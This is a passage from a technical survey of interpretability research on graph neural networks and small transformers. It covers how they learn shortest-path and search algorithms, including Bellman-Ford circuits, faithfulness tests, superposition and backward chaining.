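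The intermediate values may be scaled versions of the distances. In the sparse solution that Nerem and colleagues describe, the first layer multiplies both the distance and the edge length by some number $c$, and the second layer multiplies the incoming distance by $1/c$ to reverse the scaling. If $c$ were 0.5, node a in the example would have the value 2 after the first layer, and b would have 0.5. The second layer would double b's value to 1 and add the edge length of 2, giving the correct distance of 3. Someone looking for exact distances after the first layer would find values that are all off by the same factor.

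He and colleagues repeated the training from four other random starting points. Each run produced a circuit that worked the same way but used different neurons.

### Why the network had to learn Bellman-Ford

Nerem and colleagues proved that a network of this kind must implement Bellman-Ford if its training succeeds well enough. They begin with a toy network that has one layer and only five adjustable numbers, $p$, $q$, $r$, $b$ and $c$:

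$$h_v = \sigma\Big(r \cdot \min_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} \sigma\big(p\, x_u + q\, w_{uv} + b\big) + c\Big)$$

Here $x_u$ is node $u$'s distance at the start of the step, and $\sigma$ is ReLU. If $r$ is positive and $b$ is not negative, the network performs a Bellman-Ford step exactly when $rp = rq = 1$ and $rb + c = 0$.

Correct answers on eight tiny graphs are enough to fix these values. Four of the graphs have a single edge, of length 2, 4, 6 or 8, and the right answer at the far end is that length. As the edge gets longer, the network's output can only stay flat or follow one sloping line. The flat parts can't produce all four answers, so at least two must lie on the slope. Two points determine a line, which gives $rq = 1$ and $rb + c = 0$. The other four graphs have a second edge of length 0 and fix $rp$ in the same way, by testing whether the network passes on a distance it already has.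 A network that gets all eight right will therefore perform the step correctly on a graph of any size.

A network with thousands of weights could fit the same graphs in many other ways. To exclude these, Nerem and colleagues add a penalty for every parameter that isn't zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{MAE}} + \eta\, \|\theta\|_0$$

The first term is the average absolute error, $\|\theta\|_0$ is the number of non-zero parameters, and $\eta$ is the penalty for each one. For $K$ steps of Bellman-Ford, a network with $L$ layers and perceptrons of depth $m$ needs at least $mL + mK + K$ non-zero parameters, which is ten when all three values are 2. Nerem and colleagues show that a network with fewer parameters makes large errors on at least one of their chosen training graphs, while each parameter above this number adds an unnecessary penalty. A network close to the lowest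 possible loss must therefore have exactly the minimum number, and a network that small can fit the training graphs only by running Bellman-Ford.

The theorem itself is quantitative. Let $M$ be the number of nodes in the training graphs that have a path from the source, and suppose the loss is within $\epsilon$ of its lowest possible value, where

$$0 < \epsilon < \eta < \frac{1}{2M(mL + mK + K)}$$

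Then for every node of every permitted graph, the output $h_v$ satisfies

$$(1 - M\epsilon)\, d_v^{(K)} \leq h_v \leq (1 + M\epsilon)\, d_v^{(K)}$$

For the two-layer network, these conditions make $M\epsilon$ smaller than 1/20, so the theorem guarantees every two-step distance to within 5%.

For the guarantee to hold, the network must combine messages by taking their minimum, use ReLU perceptrons and have at least as many layers as there are steps to learn. Edge lengths can't be negative, and their sum must be smaller than the placeholder. The training set has to include the chosen graphs. Most importantly, the loss has to be close to its global minimum, and the theorem doesn't show that training will bring it that low.

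Ordinary training can't minimise this loss directly, because a count of non-zero weights gives no useful gradient. Nerem and colleagues penalised the sum of absolute weights instead, then checked that the trained network met the theorem's condition. This is a sensible way to use the result, since the lowest possible loss is known in advance and anyone can compare a finished network with it. The test error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. They also fed the network's output back in as input, so that three passes gave six steps. On random graphs of 1,000 nodes, the error after six steps was 0.0041 with the penalty and 0.0951 without it.

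Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, brought the theory closer to practice. Their version penalises a weighted sum of the weights' absolute values, which training can minimise directly, and needs only $K + 1$ training graphs, all of them paths. But the network must have exactly $K$ layers and send a single number in each message. The penalty strength and the training graphs' edge lengths also grow exponentially with $K$. Like the earlier theorem, it doesn't guarantee that gradient descent finds a good enough solution. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* proves its guarantee differently, but it assumes infinitely wide perceptrons and trains them on binary instructions for the algorithm's individual operations, so the network doesn't have to discover the algorithm from solved examples.

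### Pruning in a network that already works

The full network of He and colleagues performed well on the large test graphs after about 1,000 epochs, almost as soon as it fitted its training data. But the ten connections of the final circuit didn't work on their own until about epoch 3,000. In between, the network relied first on the larger circuit of 73 connections and then on the one of 31, which had test losses of 0.0578 and 0.0565. Someone tracking only accuracy on new graphs would not have noticed that the mechanism was still changing.

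This differs from *grokking*, where a network fits its training data early but starts to work on new data only much later. It also differs from cases where other researchers found leftover circuits that had memorised training examples or followed crude rules. He and colleagues report that the surplus connections in their network were a necessary part of the working circuit while they lasted.

The penalty would probably remove them anyway. Suppose two connections in a row have to pass on a distance unchanged. A single route with both weights at 1 adds 2 to the penalty. Two parallel routes that each carry half of the distance need weights of about 0.71, and the four weights together add 2.83. Both versions compute the same thing, but the single route adds less to the penalty, so training slowly moves the network towards it.

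The circuit can take a long time to shrink to its final size. In an earlier version of the experiment, it had 20 connections at epoch 10,000 and reached its final 17 only around epoch 18,000. Anyone comparing circuit sizes in two networks should therefore check that the circuits have stopped shrinking, not just that the networks have stopped improving.

### A shortcut that the test set missed

He and colleagues also trained a network to compute both each node's distance from the source and whether the node is reachable from it within two steps. The second task has its own textbook method, breadth-first search, and the network received a separate input for it, set to 1 at the source and 0 elsewhere. The second input and output brought the number of connections to 18,432. The trained network had a test loss of 0.0519 on distances and classified reachability correctly for every test node.

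Its circuit had 11 connections and was almost identical to the one for distances alone. When He and colleagues read the weights by hand, they found that the network computed reachability as

$$\text{output} = -0.2927\, z + 2.6463$$

where $z$ is a neuron that holds the network's internal version of the distance. A positive output means "reachable". The output changes sign at $z = 2.6463 / 0.2927 \approx 9.04$, so the network calls a node reachable if its internal distance is below about 9. It has not learned a separate breadth-first search.

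On its own, the 11-connection circuit classified 98.3% of the test nodes correctly. Without it, the network's accuracy was 82.0%, the same as labelling every node reachable, and the distance loss rose to about 58,038. The four repeat runs again produced circuits that did the same thing with different neurons, so the shortcut wasn't an accident of one training run.

Unreachable nodes keep a value near the placeholder of 1,000, so a cut-off just below 1,000 would correctly decide reachability for every graph on which the distances are right. The network's cut-off is instead at 9. If $z$ is on the same scale as the true distance, a node joined to the source by a single edge of length 20 would get an output of about −3.2, and the network would classify it as unreachable. The cut-off may be at 9 because the longest of the specially chosen training paths has length 4 + 5 = 9.

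A test set exposes this error only if it contains reachable nodes beyond the cut-off. The network made no mistakes on the 300 test graphs, even though they were much larger than the training graphs and had different shapes. Inspecting the network, unlike testing it, produced a formula that predicts which new inputs will make it fail. This seems to me a better argument for looking inside such networks than the ten-connection circuit, which confirmed an existing theoretical prediction.

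### How much depends on the set-up

The earlier version of the experiment shows what happens when the architecture provides a little less of the algorithm. Its graphs had no self-loops, so the minimum covered a node's neighbours but not the node's own value. In the three-node example, the first step would then replace the source's distance of 0 with min(1,000 + 4, 1,000 + 1) = 1,001. The network had to learn the missing comparison, and it did so with the identity

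$$\min\{x_{\text{nbr}},\, x_{\text{self}}\} = x_{\text{nbr}} - \text{ReLU}(x_{\text{nbr}} - x_{\text{self}})$$

where $x_{\text{nbr}}$ is the best value from the neighbours and $x_{\text{self}}$ is the node's own. For the source, this gives 1,001 − 1,001 = 0. The learned version was only approximate, since two weights that should have been equal and opposite were 0.5905 and −0.6102. The complete circuit had 17 connections instead of 10 and a test loss of 0.0599. It was still readable, but a single missing comparison had made it 70% larger. A network that had to learn the whole minimum over any number of neighbours would presumably be harder still.

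Wittig and colleagues prove that a standard message-passing network can't compute shortest-path distances unless its input marks the source node. In their experiments on three sets of 64-node graphs, the test error was between 0.83 and 0.98 without the mark and below 0.004 with it.

The sparsity penalty pushed most of the unneeded weights towards zero, which made the important connections easier to find. He and colleagues found the same ten connections when they ignored the network's activations and ranked connections by the size of their weights. Ranking by the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight did worse and needed 12 connections. In their larger network for seven algorithms, which was less sparse, ranking by weight was usually the weakest method. So the shortest-path network is not a hard test of circuit discovery. Its sparsity also makes it less surprising that the network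 fails without those ten connections.

The task is smaller than "graphs of up to 200 nodes" suggests, because the network computes only two steps and the test loss leaves out nodes that are further away. In a complete graph, every node is one edge from the source. In the random graphs, each pair of nodes has a 50% chance of being joined by an edge, so nearly every node of a large graph is within two edges of the source. The larger graphs therefore test whether the network can pick the best of many more routes, not whether it can carry out a longer computation. The six-step results of Nerem and colleagues are better evidence about longer computations, although the researchers supplied the repetition by running the network three times.

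Finally, He and colleagues already knew from the theory which algorithm to look for, how many connections it needed and roughly how the weights should relate to one another. That makes the network an excellent check on their method, because a method that missed the ten connections would have been suspect. It is weaker evidence that GNNs are easy to interpret, since an investigator usually has to work out the algorithm as well as find where the network runs it. The reachability shortcut comes closer to that situation, because He and colleagues could have expected a breadth-first search and found something else. But even there, the whole explanation was one extra connection in a circuit they already understood.

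## Do graph networks follow the algorithms they are designed for?

Graph networks don't always follow the algorithms they are designed for, even when they give the right answers. The shortest-path network in the previous section ran Bellman-Ford almost exactly, but its design already contained much of the algorithm. Saldyt and Kambhampati studied graph attention networks, whose design contains less of it. They set the weights of some networks by hand to run a textbook algorithm exactly, trained other networks in the usual way, and compared the two. The trained networks were often accurate but took different steps.

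### Algorithms written into the weights

Saldyt and Kambhampati call setting the weights by hand *neural compilation*, because it turns a program into weights. In their compiled Bellman-Ford, each node has four numbers: the shortest distance from the source found so far, whether the search has reached the node (1 or 0), the node before it on the best route, and its own identifier.

In the graph from the previous section, edge s–a has length 4, s–b has length 1 and b–a has length 2. The nodes s, a and b have the identifiers 0, 0.33 and 0.67. After one step, node a holds (4, 1, 0, 0.33), meaning that it is at distance 4 on a route that comes from s. After two steps it holds (3, 1, 0.67, 0.33), because the route through b is shorter. This happens because each node attends almost entirely to the neighbour that gives the shortest total distance. If the search hasn't reached any of a node's neighbours,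 the node keeps its old values. A network with about 500 parameters can do this.

The trained networks were larger, with 128 numbers per node. Saldyt and Kambhampati trained them on three algorithms: breadth-first search, Bellman-Ford, and depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before backing up. The training data came from CLRS, a benchmark of textbook algorithms that supplies each algorithm's intermediate steps, known as *hints*, as well as its final answers. For each node, the network had to predict the node from which the algorithm reached it. The training graphs had 4 to 16 nodes, and the test graphs were larger.

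| Algorithm | Trained with hints: mean (best) | Trained on answers only: mean (best) |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 94.8% (99.7%) | 98.7% (100%) |
| Bellman-Ford | 86.6% (92.2%) | 90.1% (91.8%) |
| Depth-first search | 11.8% (21.0%) | 16.5% (20.6%) |

The networks clearly didn't need hints, but the table doesn't prove that hints do harm. Some runs with hints used slightly different settings, such as an added regularisation term, and Saldyt and Kambhampati say that this lowered the averages for breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford. The best Bellman-Ford network was trained with hints. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (2023) had also dropped hints, and for several tasks added a training term that favours similar internal representations for inputs on which the algorithm takes the same steps.

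The network failed at depth-first search only on graphs larger than those used in training, where its accuracy was about 99%. Depth-first search has longer and more complicated hints than breadth-first search, so Saldyt and Kambhampati tested whether that was the cause. Accuracy on breadth-first search was still 92.9% when they lengthened its hints to cover one neighbour at a time, and accuracy on depth-first search stayed at 11.7% when they simplified its hints. They suggest that gradient descent is best at learning algorithms that many processors could finish quickly in parallel, and depth-first search probably isn't one of them. However, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, list two other designs, one of them their own, that score 100% on depth-first search on graphs of 64 nodes. The difficulty therefore depends on the network and its training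 as well as on the algorithm.

### Right answers by other steps

Saldyt and Kambhampati measured algorithmic faithfulness by how often the network correctly predicts the algorithm's intermediate values and by how closely its attention matches that of the compiled network. In the three-node example, a faithful network would predict a distance of 4 for node a after the first step, and node a would attend to node b in the second step.

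Trained networks followed the algorithm reasonably well in the early steps, then diverged from it. This happened even for breadth-first search, where nearly all the final answers were correct. Across the trained networks, Saldyt and Kambhampati found no strong relationship between accuracy and either measure of faithfulness. High accuracy on larger graphs is therefore poor evidence that a network runs the textbook algorithm.

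Both measures can understate how closely a network follows the algorithm, though. The intermediate predictions pass through an output layer, and Saldyt and Kambhampati point out that a network might encode which nodes the search has reached even if that layer fails to decode it. The attention measure compares the network with only one way of running the algorithm. Unlike the swap tests described earlier, neither measure involves changing an activation and observing the effect. The results show that the trained networks don't resemble the compiled ones, but they don't show what the trained networks do instead.

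The networks may postpone part of the computation. Their output layers also receive the edge lengths, and for some tasks these layers add quantities and take a maximum. A network could therefore do the last addition and comparison in the output layers, and an investigator who looked only at the message passing would miss them.

The compiled networks prove that an exact solution exists, so the trained ones didn't fail for lack of capacity. Saldyt and Kambhampati also trained tiny networks with four numbers per node from 1,024 random starting points. Even with architectural changes that make the exact solution easy to write down, the best Bellman-Ford network reached only 88.8% accuracy. When they trained compiled networks further, starting from the exact solution, average accuracy fell to about 81% in one test and 82% in another, and varied greatly with the order of the training examples.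 Ordinary training can evidently fail to find a readable solution and can also move a network away from one.

### Why the minimum-aggregating network was different

Nerem and colleagues' theory and the ten-connection circuit give much stronger support to the idea that a graph neural network (GNN) can follow Bellman-Ford. Their network differs from the attention networks in at least four ways that could explain the better result: it takes an exact minimum, its messages include edge lengths, it has only two steps to learn, and its training penalised large weights.

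Attention uses a softmax, which gives a weighted average and so only approximates a minimum. Suppose the distance to node a is 3 through one neighbour and 4 through another, and the attention scores are −3 and −4. The weights are then 0.73 and 0.27, and the average is 3.27. With a hundred neighbours at 4, the best neighbour's weight falls to 0.026 and the average rises to 3.97. Multiplying all the scores by ten brings the average down to about 3.005, but training on small graphs may not require scores that far apart. An exact minimum gives 3 in every case. For this reason, among others, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova make each node attend to exactly one neighbour.

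Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković (2023), in *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*, proposed the opposite change, replacing a maximum with a softmax. A maximum sends the training signal back only through the neighbour it picked. If two values are close and the network picks the wrong one, training can reinforce the mistake without testing the alternative. Together with one other change, the softmax improved a leading model on most of the 30 algorithms in CLRS. A softmax can't simply be treated as a flaw, then, because it may make an algorithm easier to learn even if it makes it harder to execute exactly.

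Leaving edge lengths out of the messages seems to reduce accuracy only slightly in the larger networks. When Saldyt and Kambhampati let their attention networks include the lengths, mean accuracy on Bellman-Ford rose from 86.6% to 90.7%, but the best result rose only from 92.2% to 92.7%. The 86.6% mean comes from the same mixed set of runs as in the table, so part of the four-point gain may be an artefact. In the tiny networks, changes to the architecture raised the mean much more, from 39.0% to 74.4%. Larger networks probably have enough capacity to pass the lengths another way, for example through the attention scores, which would improve their accuracy but make them harder to interpret.

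The number of steps matters when each step is slightly wrong. On the largest test graphs used by Nerem and colleagues, the error of the network trained without a sparsity penalty grew about fivefold between two steps and six, while the error of the network trained with the penalty barely changed. Mirjanić and colleagues found a similar problem in a network trained on Bellman-Ford, which sometimes replaced correct answers with wrong ones. The textbook algorithm never does this. Nearly every node with a wrong final answer had the right one at some earlier step, and only about 1% of nodes never had it.

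The penalty clearly helped in the minimum-aggregating network. Some of Saldyt and Kambhampati's attention networks also had a regularisation term, but including those networks lowered the average. Nerem and colleagues' guarantee that the sparsest accurate network runs Bellman-Ford applies to their architecture and chosen training graphs, not to attention networks trained on random graphs.

The larger network of He and colleagues learned seven algorithms at once. It takes an exact maximum over neighbours and its messages include edge data, but its test accuracy was 82.6% on Bellman-Ford and 36.4% on depth-first search. An exact maximum and access to edge lengths were therefore not enough for perfect accuracy. The network was also less sparse than Saldyt and Kambhampati's, repeated its layers many times and had to share its weights among the seven tasks. We can't compare the two networks' accuracies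 closely, because the test graphs and training differ.

None of these experiments changes the four factors one at a time on the same task. The factors most likely work together: the exact minimum and the edge lengths make the correct step simple to express, the penalty and the chosen graphs lead training to that step, and an exact step can then be repeated. The clean circuit is therefore a result about one carefully matched design, and we shouldn't expect the same from an arbitrary GNN.

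### What the node vectors contain

Mirjanić and colleagues also examined the node vectors in a simplified network that was trained on Bellman-Ford and used 128 numbers per node. They merged each graph's node vectors into one vector per step and looked for the directions in which the merged vectors varied most. Three directions accounted for 96.4% of the variation, so the network used only a small part of the space available to it.

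They then tested whether graphs that need the same sequence of choices have similar vectors. To produce such graphs, they gave each node $v$ an arbitrary number $h(v)$ and changed the length of each directed edge:

$$\hat{w}(u,v) = w(u,v) + h(u) - h(v)$$

In the three-node graph, setting $h(b)$ to 0.5 and the others to 0 changes the edge from s to b from 1 to 0.5 and the edge from b to a from 2 to 2.5. The route through b still has length 3, which is shorter than the direct edge of 4, so the algorithm makes the same choices. The vectors of graphs related in this way formed clearly separate clusters. Noise along a cluster's main direction reduced accuracy from 93.6% to 88.6%, while the same noise in random directions reduced it only to 93.2%. So the network depends on those directions, although what each one represents is still unclear.

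The vectors had two weaknesses. Values that were close together became hard to tell apart, which Mirjanić and colleagues called a loss of resolution, and the network performed poorly on values outside its training range. A long path can cause the second problem even if each edge has a familiar length. To address this, the researchers shrank all the vectors slightly at each step, so that values a little too large would return to the familiar range. This early work covered one algorithm and a simplified network, but the two weaknesses help explain why a nearly correct procedure can go wrong on larger graphs.

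Pertl and colleagues asked how many features share directions in a GNN. For $k$ feature directions, they computed

$$\text{SI} = \frac{k}{\exp\big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\big)}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how strongly the directions spread along each independent axis, so the denominator is the effective number of axes used. A value of 1 means that features don't share axes. Three directions at 120 degrees in a plane use two axes equally, which gives 3/2 = 1.5 features per axis.

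In one experiment, the graphs were chains of 20 nodes, and most nodes had one of 16 types. The network had to report which types occurred on two adjacent nodes. As Pertl and colleagues widened the last layer, the overlap between features first fell, then rose when the width was close to 16, and then fell again. They think that around this point the network uses extra width to form new features, and only later to separate them. In wide networks, the features of the graph as a whole were almost ideally separated. The features of individual nodes often overlapped at least as much as random directions would, which weakens the argument that GNNs are readable because each node has its own vector.

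A second experiment suggests that lack of space isn't the only cause. The task was to detect certain pairs of cycles, such as a triangle and a hexagon, in the same graph. The networks had 16 numbers per node and needed only four features, one for each cycle length from three to six. Pertl and colleagues trained each type of network 250 times and fitted probes for whether a node lay inside each kind of cycle. At least two probe directions were nearly parallel, meaning within about 26 degrees of the same or opposite direction, in 87.8% of graph convolutional networks, which average over neighbours, in 64.1% of attention networks, and in 44.4% of graph isomorphism networks, which add the neighbours' vectors and apply a small perceptron.

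Many of these networks were still accurate. A GNN detects cycles from walks that return to their starting node, and detectors for similar cycle lengths use many of the same short walks. The detectors' directions are therefore close together regardless of how many dimensions are available, and later layers use the small remaining differences to distinguish the cycles.

Taking a maximum instead of a mean when merging the node vectors reduced these shares to 78.8%, 63.0% and 41.2%, but only the first reduction is substantial. In the merged vectors, near-parallel pairs became more common in attention networks (from 10.0% to 12.2%) and isomorphism networks (from 1.1% to 9.2%). Pertl and colleagues reduced sharing among node features more reliably by combining neighbours in the last round of message passing with an average that gives extra influence to large values. A setting $p$ moves this average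 from the ordinary mean at $p = 1$ towards the maximum as $p$ increases. The training signal to each value $x$ is then proportional to $|x|^{p-1}$. With $p = 3$, a value of 2 receives four times the signal of a value of 1, so training concentrates each feature in the few numbers where it is already strong.

This may partly explain why the minimum-aggregating network had such readable neurons, although its sparsity penalty could also explain that. Pertl and colleagues studied pattern recognition, not algorithm execution, so we can't tell from their results whether superposition caused the attention networks to drift from Bellman-Ford. To make a GNN more readable, they recommend widening it, combining values sharply, and replacing the final ReLU with a version that lets a small negative signal through. An ordinary ReLU can set one of its outputs to zero for every graph, which leaves the features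 less space to share.

### Building in readable steps

Researchers can make a network's vectors more readable by restricting what they contain. Georgiev, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) did this with a *concept bottleneck* in *Algorithmic Concept-Based Explainable Reasoning*. At each step, their GNN predicts a few named yes-or-no properties of every node and computes its answer from these properties alone. For breadth-first search, the properties could be "the search has reached this node" and "the search has reached one of its neighbours". They could then extract a logical rule, such as "mark the node as reached if either property holds". They reported accuracy comparable to that of ordinary GNNs.

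The drawback is that someone has to choose the properties and label them for every node at every step of training. The rule also explains only the last part of the computation. The network must first compute whether a neighbour has been reached by passing messages between nodes, and that part remains an ordinary neural network. If the difficulty of an algorithm lies in collecting information from neighbours, the bottleneck can leave the hardest part unexplained.

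Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also restrict the message passing. In their network, each node and edge is always in one of a fixed number of *states*, such as "reached" or "not reached". Each node attends to exactly one neighbour, and its next state depends only on its current state and the message it receives. The network keeps numbers such as edge lengths separate from the states, and they affect the states only by determining which of several equally important neighbours a node attends to.

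The network still has to add distances. For this it has a separate unit, which updates the number $s_i$ at node $i$ by

$$s_i^{t+1} = \text{inc}(x_i^t) + \text{keep}(x_i^t)\, s_i^t + \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} \text{push}(e_{ji}^t)\, s_{ji}^t$$

Here $x_i$ and $e_{ji}$ are node and edge states, $s_{ji}$ is the number on the edge from $j$ to $i$, and inc, keep and push are each 0 or 1. A matching rule updates the numbers on edges. In the three-node graph, b can push its distance of 1 onto the edge towards a. The edge keeps its own length of 2, so it holds 3, which it can push to node a at the next step. The network learns when to use each operation but does not have to learn addition.

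Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained this design on graphs of at most 16 nodes and tested it on graphs of up to 1,600. On six tasks, including shortest paths and depth-first search, it got every node of every test graph right in all five training runs. On the largest shortest-path graphs, the better of two ordinary GNNs got 84.5% of nodes right but did not get any entire graph right. A single discrete network trained on all the tasks together was also perfect. Without the discrete states, the design did no better than the ordinary GNNs.

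Because there are so few states, an investigator can list every combination of state and message and check that each leads to the right next state. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova did this for their trained networks, and also checked that the attention always selected the better edge. If every check passes, the network is correct on graphs of any size, which no finite set of test graphs could establish. The small perceptrons that compute the transitions are as hard to interpret as any others, but investigators don't need to interpret them if they have a complete table of inputs and outputs.

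All this depends on hints, which determine what the network's states mean. During training, each step begins from the algorithm's true state, and the number of steps is also set outside the network. Saldyt and Kambhampati's attention networks received hints too, but made little use of them in their later steps. A continuous network can satisfy the hints approximately and compute its answer some other way, whereas a discrete one has nowhere else to store the information. Because the hints define the states, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova specified the explanation before training. They show that a GNN can learn a known algorithm in a form that people can verify, which is different from discovering how an unfamiliar network works.

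Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's attempt to train networks without hints illustrates the difference. They tried only breadth-first search, the simplest case, and searched over training settings and numbers of states, but no network reached a perfect validation score. When they examined the best ones, they found that a network with $k$ states mostly used them to number the nodes by distance from the start, which works only up to distance $k$. A correct solution needs just two node states and two edge states, so the extra states had allowed a shortcut. They conclude that one should look for the perfectly performing network with the fewest states, much as Nerem and colleagues look for the fewest non-zero weights.

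The design also excludes some simple operations. For example, a node that takes input from one neighbour at a time can't average over all of them in a single step. Several CLRS algorithms would need further additions to the network.

### Networks that output their own explanations

Self-explaining GNNs need no hints and work on tasks with no known algorithm. Typically, one part of the network selects a piece of the input graph and another part makes the prediction from that piece, which the network outputs as its explanation. This design doesn't guarantee that the explanation is faithful. If message passing happens before the selection, the vectors of the selected nodes already contain information about nodes that the explanation leaves out.

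Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) showed in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* that several popular designs explain a prediction by, in effect, looking for the smallest piece of the graph that leads to the same prediction. This works for some tasks, such as detecting whether a graph contains a certain pattern, but in general the explanations can be uninformative and conflict with standard definitions of faithfulness. Suppose a network reports whether a graph contains a red node. If the graph does, one red node is a good explanation. If every node is blue, any single blue node leads to the same answer of "no", but pointing to it doesn't show that the network had to check all the others. Azzolin and colleagues propose adding a second channel that states simple rules.

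The explanations may not even be stable. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) is about networks that select a different explanation when given their own explanation as input.

A circuit shows how a network computes its output, which even a perfect selection would not. In the three-node graph, the best possible explanation of a's distance is the path from s through b to a, and that explanation could be the same whether the network used Bellman-Ford, used Dijkstra's algorithm or had memorised the graph.

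## What do transformers compute on the same graph problems?

Small transformers can also learn graph algorithms that people can follow, even when they receive the graph as a string of tokens. The algorithms researchers have found so far differ from Bellman-Ford and from one another. In a graph neural network (GNN), researchers know beforehand which vector belongs to which node and often have a good idea of the algorithm, but in a transformer they usually have to work out both.

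### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a transformer with six layers and 1.2 million weights to find paths in trees. Each tree had 16 nodes, each with at most two children. The input listed the edges, then the goal, which was always a leaf (a node without children), and then the root. The network had to output the whole path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the entire path right for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees. Brinkmann and colleagues' formula gives about $2 \times 10^{20}$ possible trees, so the network can't have memorised them.

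Suppose a tree has the edges 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 2→5, 3→6 and 5→7, and the goal is node 7. The path is 1, 2, 5, 7. The first step is difficult because node 1 has two children, and neither edge shows which child leads to 7. Working backwards from 7 is easier because every node except the root has exactly one parent.

The network works backwards from the goal. For each edge, the attention head in the first layer copies the parent into the token for the child, so the second token of 5→7 holds both 5 and 7. The same head copies the goal into the last token of the input, where the network produces its answer. In the second layer, the head at the last token finds the edge that ends in the goal, 7, and copies its parent, 5. In the third layer it finds the edge that ends in 5 and copies 2. In the fourth it finds the edge that ends in 2 and copies 1, which is the current node, so the next node on the path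 must be 2. The network outputs 2 and repeats the procedure from the new last token.

Brinkmann and colleagues call this *backward chaining*. The first layer only prepares the edges, so six layers can climb at most five of them.

Probes support the first step. A probe on the child's token identified the edge with an F1 score of 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). A probe on the parent's token scored only 0.19, because the parent comes before the child and each token in this kind of transformer can attend only to earlier ones.

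A test called *causal scrubbing* gives stronger evidence for the climbing. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the output of the head in layer $\ell$ with its output on another tree that had the same node $\ell - 1$ edges above the goal. In the example, they could replace the third layer's output with one from any tree where node 2 is two edges above the goal. If that node is the only relevant information the head passes on, the swap should not increase the loss. They scored each swap much as researchers score a circuit's faithfulness, with 0 for the loss of random guessing and 1 for the original network's loss. The scores were close to 1 for paths of up to five edges. This is much better evidence than an accurate probe, because the test checks whether the explanation correctly predicts which changes make no difference.

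### Paths longer than the network is deep

On longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It stores the results in tokens that no longer serve another purpose, such as commas. Brinkmann and colleagues call these *register tokens*. For example, the last token might hold the end of a path, B→C→G, while a register token holds A→E→B. Copying A→E→B into the last token extends the path back to A.

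The register tokens come before the goal in the input, so where each climb starts can't depend on the goal. Each token usually starts from the same node every time. The token at position 36, for instance, usually starts from node 6, unless node 6 is a leaf or hasn't appeared yet.

A probe recovered these partial paths with an F1 score of 0.93. Brinkmann and colleagues then replaced the contents of the register tokens with those from other trees. This had no effect on paths of up to four edges, almost no effect on paths of five, and a significant effect on longer paths. We would expect this if the network needs the registers only when the main climb is too short.

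The last two layers add a rough heuristic. Their heads attend to every edge except those that leave the current node, and each of these edges raises the score of its parent and lowers the score of its child. The two effects roughly cancel for most nodes that have children, but leaves only have their scores lowered. The current node's children don't have their scores lowered, because the heads ignore the edges that lead to them, and those with children of their own have their scores raised. The network therefore favours children of the current node that aren't leaves. This wouldn't help in the small tree, where both 2 and 3 have children, but it often helps on long paths, where the training trees have less branching.

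So the explanation consists of one clean algorithm, an extension of it and a heuristic. Brinkmann and colleagues trained the network on shuffled lists of edges but analysed it only on lists ordered from the leaves up to the root, although preliminary checks suggested that other orders produce similar mechanisms. They also made the network easier to study by giving it one attention head per layer and using different tokens for the same node as a parent and as a child.

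The limit on depth comes partly from the output format, which requires the network to choose the first step of the path before it can write anything down. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, proved that a single-layer transformer can learn the same task if it first writes out the path from the goal to the root and then reverses it. One attention head finds the next node, and another detects when the path has reached the root and must be reversed. This network would be easier to inspect, because each intermediate result appears in its output. However, it receives each edge as a ready-made pair, so it does not have to do the work of the first layer in the six-layer network.

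### Shortest paths on a map of edges

A second transformer seems to find paths by a method that isn't in the usual textbooks. It involves the *line graph*, which has one node for each edge of the original graph and joins two nodes if their edges share an endpoint. For example, the five-node chain a–b–c–d–e has edges ab, bc, cd and de, so its line graph is a chain of four nodes.

A *spectral embedding* gives each node of a graph a position in space, so that well-connected nodes tend to be close together. It comes from a matrix called the normalised Laplacian:

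$$\bar{L}_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i = j \\ -1/\sqrt{d_i d_j} & \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ share an edge} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$. An eigenvector of this matrix is a list of numbers, one per node, that the matrix only multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, and the eigenvectors for the next smallest ones supply the coordinates. For the line graph of the chain, the second smallest eigenvalue is 0.5, and its eigenvector puts ab at 0.58, bc at 0.41, cd at −0.41 and de at −0.58. The edges are now in order along a line.

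We can use these positions to find a path from b to e. Of the two edges at b, ab is about 1.2 from de and bc is about 1.0 from it, so the path takes bc to c. From there, cd is closer to de than bc is, so the path goes to d and then e. In general, each step takes the edge at the current node that is closest to any edge at the target.

In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) arrived at this procedure by studying two-layer transformers that they trained to output shortest paths in connected graphs of 3 to 10 nodes, where every edge counts as one step. The best accuracy on unseen graphs was 99.42%, and one-layer networks could not learn the task. Cohen and colleagues found no evidence of backward chaining or of textbook methods such as Bellman-Ford.

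In the input, a marker token followed each edge. After the first layer, the distances between these markers' vectors correlated strongly with the distances between the edges in the spectral embedding of the line graph (0.92 in the network with four heads). In the second layer, one head attended to the edges at the current node and another to the edges at the target. Cohen and colleagues then programmed the procedure without a neural network, and it found a shortest path in 99.32% of test cases.

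The similar accuracies are weaker evidence than they look, because two methods that are both right more than 99% of the time will mostly agree, however they work. Knowing whether they fail on the same graphs would be more informative. The programmed version also needed more than one coordinate for about 20% of the graphs. Cohen and colleagues increased the number for these, apparently until the method succeeded.

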